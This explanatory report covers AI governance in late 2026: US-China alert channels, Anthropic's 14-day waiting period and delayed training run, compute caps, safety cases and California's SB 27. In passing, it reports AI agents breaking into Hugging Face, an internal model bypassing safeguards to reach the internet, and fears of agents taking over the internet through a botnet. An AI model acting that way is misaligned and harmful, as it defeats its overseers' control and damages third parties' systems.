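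On 20 September, less than two weeks after ruling out a pause, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he left chip export controls out of the proposal. After a summit in Washington later that week, both sides confirmed that they would create the channel and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI".

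Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. But a government can send a warning only once it knows what has happened, and OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

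EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent had said a week earlier that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight.

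Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026). Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

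BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety but does not explain what these would require. It also reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved.

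Xi's position does not prove that China would accept a slowdown. A country that is behind gives up less by agreeing to a common limit, and the AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. A country also gives up nothing by calling for cooperation while the other side refuses. But Bessent's claim that China won't pause is untested too. The measures the two governments have announced deal with warnings, testing and oversight, and none of them involves either country slowing down.

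Chinese developers were not part of the White House accord. One of them, Zhipu, had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but was missing from METR's later list of developers with published safety policies. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from China's Fudan University, treated Anthropic's June essay with suspicion and pointed to the company's plans to sell shares.

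### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public days before that essay, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Investors could take the company's warning that its AI may soon build its own successor as a sign that the product is very powerful. A common limit might also help the leading companies by making it harder for newcomers to catch up.

But investors seem to dislike the prospect of a slowdown. AI stocks fell after the company leaders called for one in September, and Martin sees the planned share offerings as a strong incentive for Anthropic and OpenAI not to slow down. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may have cost it little, since Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described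 a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The timing of the June essay is therefore a reason for caution, but weak evidence that Anthropic did not mean what it said.

Lobbying is better evidence, because it shows which rules a company will accept. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios.

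Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's position on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that the company wanted mandatory national safety rules and supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. He also endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them before the recent jump in capabilities. The company may really have changed its mind, but its late support does not refute Bores's account of what it did earlier. Lehane also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop. If OpenAI means this, it should support laws that include them.

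Anthropic faced a similar charge in October, after Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. To block a model under Anthropic's version, the government would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. This requirement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public support for a brake, since a model that speeds up research may pose no imminent danger that a court could recognise. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on this point was too imprecise and promised to rewrite it, but that addresses only part of the criticism.

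Other sceptics think the danger itself is exaggerated. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported doubts about the June essay. Tom's Hardware was sarcastic about Anthropic, which had called Mythos too powerful to release and was now suggesting a pause while teaching its AI to build itself. Lehane agrees that AI is not yet driving its own development without people. Anthropic accepts that progress could stall, but thinks this unlikely.

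Building a brake can be justified without certainty about an explosion, because a brake would take years to build and might go unused. Self-interest is also a poor explanation for some of the warnings. Coxon left his job and accused both companies, including his former employer. The attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of what OpenAI gained or lost by talking about it.

### Whether the pessimists were right

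Pessimists predicted that competition would keep developers from slowing down alone. Developers now say the same, and Pachocki gives competition as the reason OpenAI works towards recursive self-improvement. Such statements are convenient, because blaming rivals gives a company an excuse to carry on. But Anthropic's conduct matches its statements, since it had already given up its promise to stop alone.

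It is less clear that developers would go on racing if they could trust one another. Axios and Martin both call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer gains by racing even if it knows its rival has stopped. Anthropic describes a stag hunt, since it expects to slow down if others verifiably do. Good inspections might be enough in a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties for cheating.

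If the insiders believe what they say about the danger, the stag hunt is more plausible. In the simple model, a 10% risk of disaster is enough to create a stag hunt when disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, and most people would think human extinction much worse than that. (Hubinger's figure covers all AI over a decade, so the risk from any one project may be lower.) But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing, because it also gains if its rivals believe it will stop.

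The companies' joint actions are a better test. As Schulman suggested, they could agree on a common trigger or a shared auditor without waiting for the US government, although antitrust law might make this difficult. In September the leaders of five frontier developers signed the same document and agreed to keep meeting, but did not limit the pace of development. The pessimists have so far been right that there would be no common restraint. They have less evidence that developers don't want it, since many of the developers' leaders publicly asked for it. The US government rejected a pause because it expects China to keep going, the same reason the companies give for not stopping alone.

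## Anthropic's waiting period and delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced two limits on its research without waiting for its rivals or the government to act. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve later ones. It also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei explained both steps in a sequel to his September essay.

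### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Amodei thought AI could come to advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

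Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one, because developers would have had no good use for the time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people much. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show what can go wrong, and he believes that one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. This argument covers only technical research, but laws and inspections also take years to develop, as Anthropic pointed out in June, and governments could have started on them in 2023.

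The September essay set out a plan with three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. They would need government help with the legal obstacles.
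3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The other two depend on other people.

These measures do not stop development altogether. In November, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

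### What stops and what continues

During the 14 days, Anthropic's staff may still use the new model for safety and security work (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). They can also use older models for any kind of research. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment. It is voluntary, so Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier.

Anthropic wants the six weeks mainly to improve the next model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if he isn't satisfied by January. Meanwhile, Anthropic's researchers can still look for better algorithms and improve existing models.

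*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports other changes that Anthropic made at the same time. The company paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better software for detecting misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Pausing releases does not slow the feedback loop, but moving senior researchers may, if their judgement is still hard to replace with AI.

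### How a wait slows the feedback loop

A waiting period lengthens the time between one model and the next, but a 14-day wait does not add a full 14 days to every cycle, because research continues with the previous model.

Suppose that research goes twice as fast with the old model as it would without AI, and 2.5 times as fast with the new one. In 14 days, staff using the old model do 28 days' worth of unassisted work, while with the new model they would have done 35. Once the wait is over, they make up the missing seven days' worth in 2.8 days. The general formula is:

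delay = length of the wait × (1 − speed with the old model / speed with the new model)

If each of six generations improves on the last by the same proportion, the waits cause a total delay of about 17 days. If every new model doubles the speed of research, each wait causes a seven-day delay, for a total of six weeks. A waiting period therefore has little effect while models improve gradually but more in a fast explosion.

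The formula holds only while a generation takes longer to build than the wait lasts. If AI could build its successor in less than 14 days, the wait would set a minimum generation time, and a chain of models that each help to build the next could have at most 26 generations a year. Ord's result then rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but growth could still be very fast. If each generation doubled the efficiency of the software, 26 generations would improve it 67 million-fold. A 90-day wait would allow only four generations a year, or a 16-fold improvement, which is not far above the recent rate of tenfold a year.

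### How much time the two steps gain

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), published a day after the announcement, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The estimates include the longer wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose on all frontier developers, which an agency could extend.

| Step | Assumption | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
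|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because other research continues in the model during the delay, and the run can use whatever researchers have learned by the time it starts.

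These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and the November acceleration had just shown that the group's model could be badly wrong. Lifland also calls the assumptions behind the 60–90-day estimate generous. A developer that improves a model a little every week could argue that most of the changes do not produce a new model, and the wait would then apply less often than in the table. If only Anthropic waits, OpenAI and Google can continue at full speed.

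Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company can lose a good part of its commercial lead without much affecting when dangerous AI arrives. The delay is better evidence that Anthropic will make a sacrifice than that the sacrifice makes the world safer. Investors don't seem to have expected the sacrifice to be large, since Parekh reports that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

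### The objection that 14 days is too little

The mathematician Olle Häggström made the harshest criticism, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity 84 more days. This is an upper limit, because he deliberately assumes that no progress happens during the waits. With the modest improvements in the worked example, the six waits would gain 17 days.

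Häggström objects more to the difference between what Amodei recommends and what he does. Amodei thinks a 60-to-90-day wait is a promising rule for the industry, but Anthropic, acting alone, has adopted only a 14-day one. Häggström argues that anyone who may be about to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever their competitors do. He supports a proposal for developers to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", which Scott Alexander has argued against.

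Competition explains some of this difference. In the worked example, a 75-day wait would set a developer back 15 days per model, so waiting on six models would use up a three-month lead. But Anthropic could have tried the longer wait on one or two models and still kept most of such a lead. The two-week wait it chose sacrifices so little that it gives little evidence of what Anthropic would do when restraint required a large sacrifice.

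Lifland welcomes the wait, partly because it gives Anthropic practice, but he disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety requires. Amodei writes that "with the right choices" people can make the risks very small, and he hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a slowdown within the United States alone probably won't be enough.

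Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice can make AI safe. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but does not think they will do the same for superintelligence.

### Whether rivals copy good practice

Amodei justifies staying at the frontier with what he calls the "race to the top". He means that a company can show that a responsible practice is possible, and that competition for staff, customers and good publicity will then push other companies to adopt it. He does not mean that Anthropic should build safe AI before anyone else builds unsafe AI. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates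 have done so.

Amodei concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He also points out that Amodei admits the method works, though less well, for a company that isn't leading.

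The best evidence for Amodei is OpenAI's response to the commitment on embedded evaluators. Hours after the September essay, Sam Altman replied that the commitment was "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same (quoted in Manton Reece's blog post, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*). In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. The head of Microsoft also endorsed the essay, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with it (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*).

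So far, there is no similar evidence for the two steps that take time. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Altman added that the limits on capability could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since a threshold can stop a developer if someone else decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. But a proposal for the whole industry requires nothing of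 OpenAI until someone adopts it.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed safeguards to reach the internet. That delay was a response to the incident and came more than two months before Anthropic announced its own. On 29 November, by contrast, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest advance, according to Constantin.

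By early December, neither company had shown any public sign of adopting a waiting period, though a few days is too short a time to judge. The practice that rivals have copied so far makes a company easier to check but does not slow it down.

### Limiting compute instead

The AI Futures Project would rather start with a cap on the share of compute that a company spends on capabilities research. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company cuts that share from 64% to 19%, raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%, and gives more compute to safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect this to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to arrange something more lasting.

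A cap takes effect immediately because it reduces both the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers a company can run. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a company cuts its research compute from 64% of the total to 15% and keeps research labour constant, progress slows to about half its former pace. Once AI does all the research, labour falls by the same proportion as compute, and progress slows to less than a quarter of its former pace.

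Tadepalli also disputes METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive, and counting those chips as a separate cause brings AI's share below half. If this is right, restricting research compute would remove more of the acceleration than it would if METR's guess were correct.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and a colleague, writing as elifland and romeo (2026), think caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and that the two would work best together. The cap slows research immediately, and the waiting period matters more later, as it does in the worked example above.

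Both the cap and the wait need inspection, because a company could obey them on the chips it reports and break them on others. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify how developers use their compute. A company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The sorting is the weak point, because much safety research also makes models more capable. The proposal's website, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), concedes that the basic version would fail against determined cheating, but argues that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Verified figures might also help the race to the top, because rivals could check that a company is slowing down when it says it is.

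The economist Li Gan questions whether safety research has to take its compute from capability research. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), a developer can take it from customers instead. Doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. A 51% chance of catastrophe is still not a good argument for continuing development. The results also depend on how quickly extra compute produces useful safety knowledge, which nobody has measured for superintelligent systems.

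### Blocking models that lack a safety case

Amodei's proposed law relies more on thresholds. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. The government could block a model if its safety and security had not kept up with its capabilities. In effect, developers would have to present a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use.

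This targets danger directly, while a compute cap also slows harmless research. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, since companies have a poor incentive to weigh the risks of their own work. But he thinks risk assessment is still so undeveloped that the decisions will depend on disputed judgements. OpenAI's restart in August had the same weakness. It is easier for an auditor to count chips than to judge whether a model would behave well once it was able to escape control.

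### Stopping first and then negotiating

Lifland would prefer an immediate pause in AI research and development. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and the two countries would then try hard to agree on a long slowdown. American developers would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing the race.

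This answers Amodei's worry about authoritarian states better than an unconditional stop would, because it includes a way to resume. It still risks part of the lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that compute is the more important advantage, and the United States has about nine times as much of it as China. At that ratio, if American companies put only 15% of their compute into research, they would together still have a third more for research than China has for all purposes. But these companies are rivals and keep their chips separate, whereas China might pool its own. Parrack considers this objection and the possibility that export controls fail.

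AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested in August that domestic regulation might be a good first step, although the group's long-term plan puts an international agreement first.

A California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, SB 27, would impose a compute cap and a waiting period from 1 April 2027. During the wait, a developer could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. In *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, think the bill might gain about a year, on a quite optimistic estimate.

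The bill also has a serious loophole. It covers only models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and better algorithms may soon let a new model below that size outperform the older, larger models a company could still use during the wait. A company could then do its research with small models and never wait. The limits may also come too late, since they would take effect a month before May 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher.
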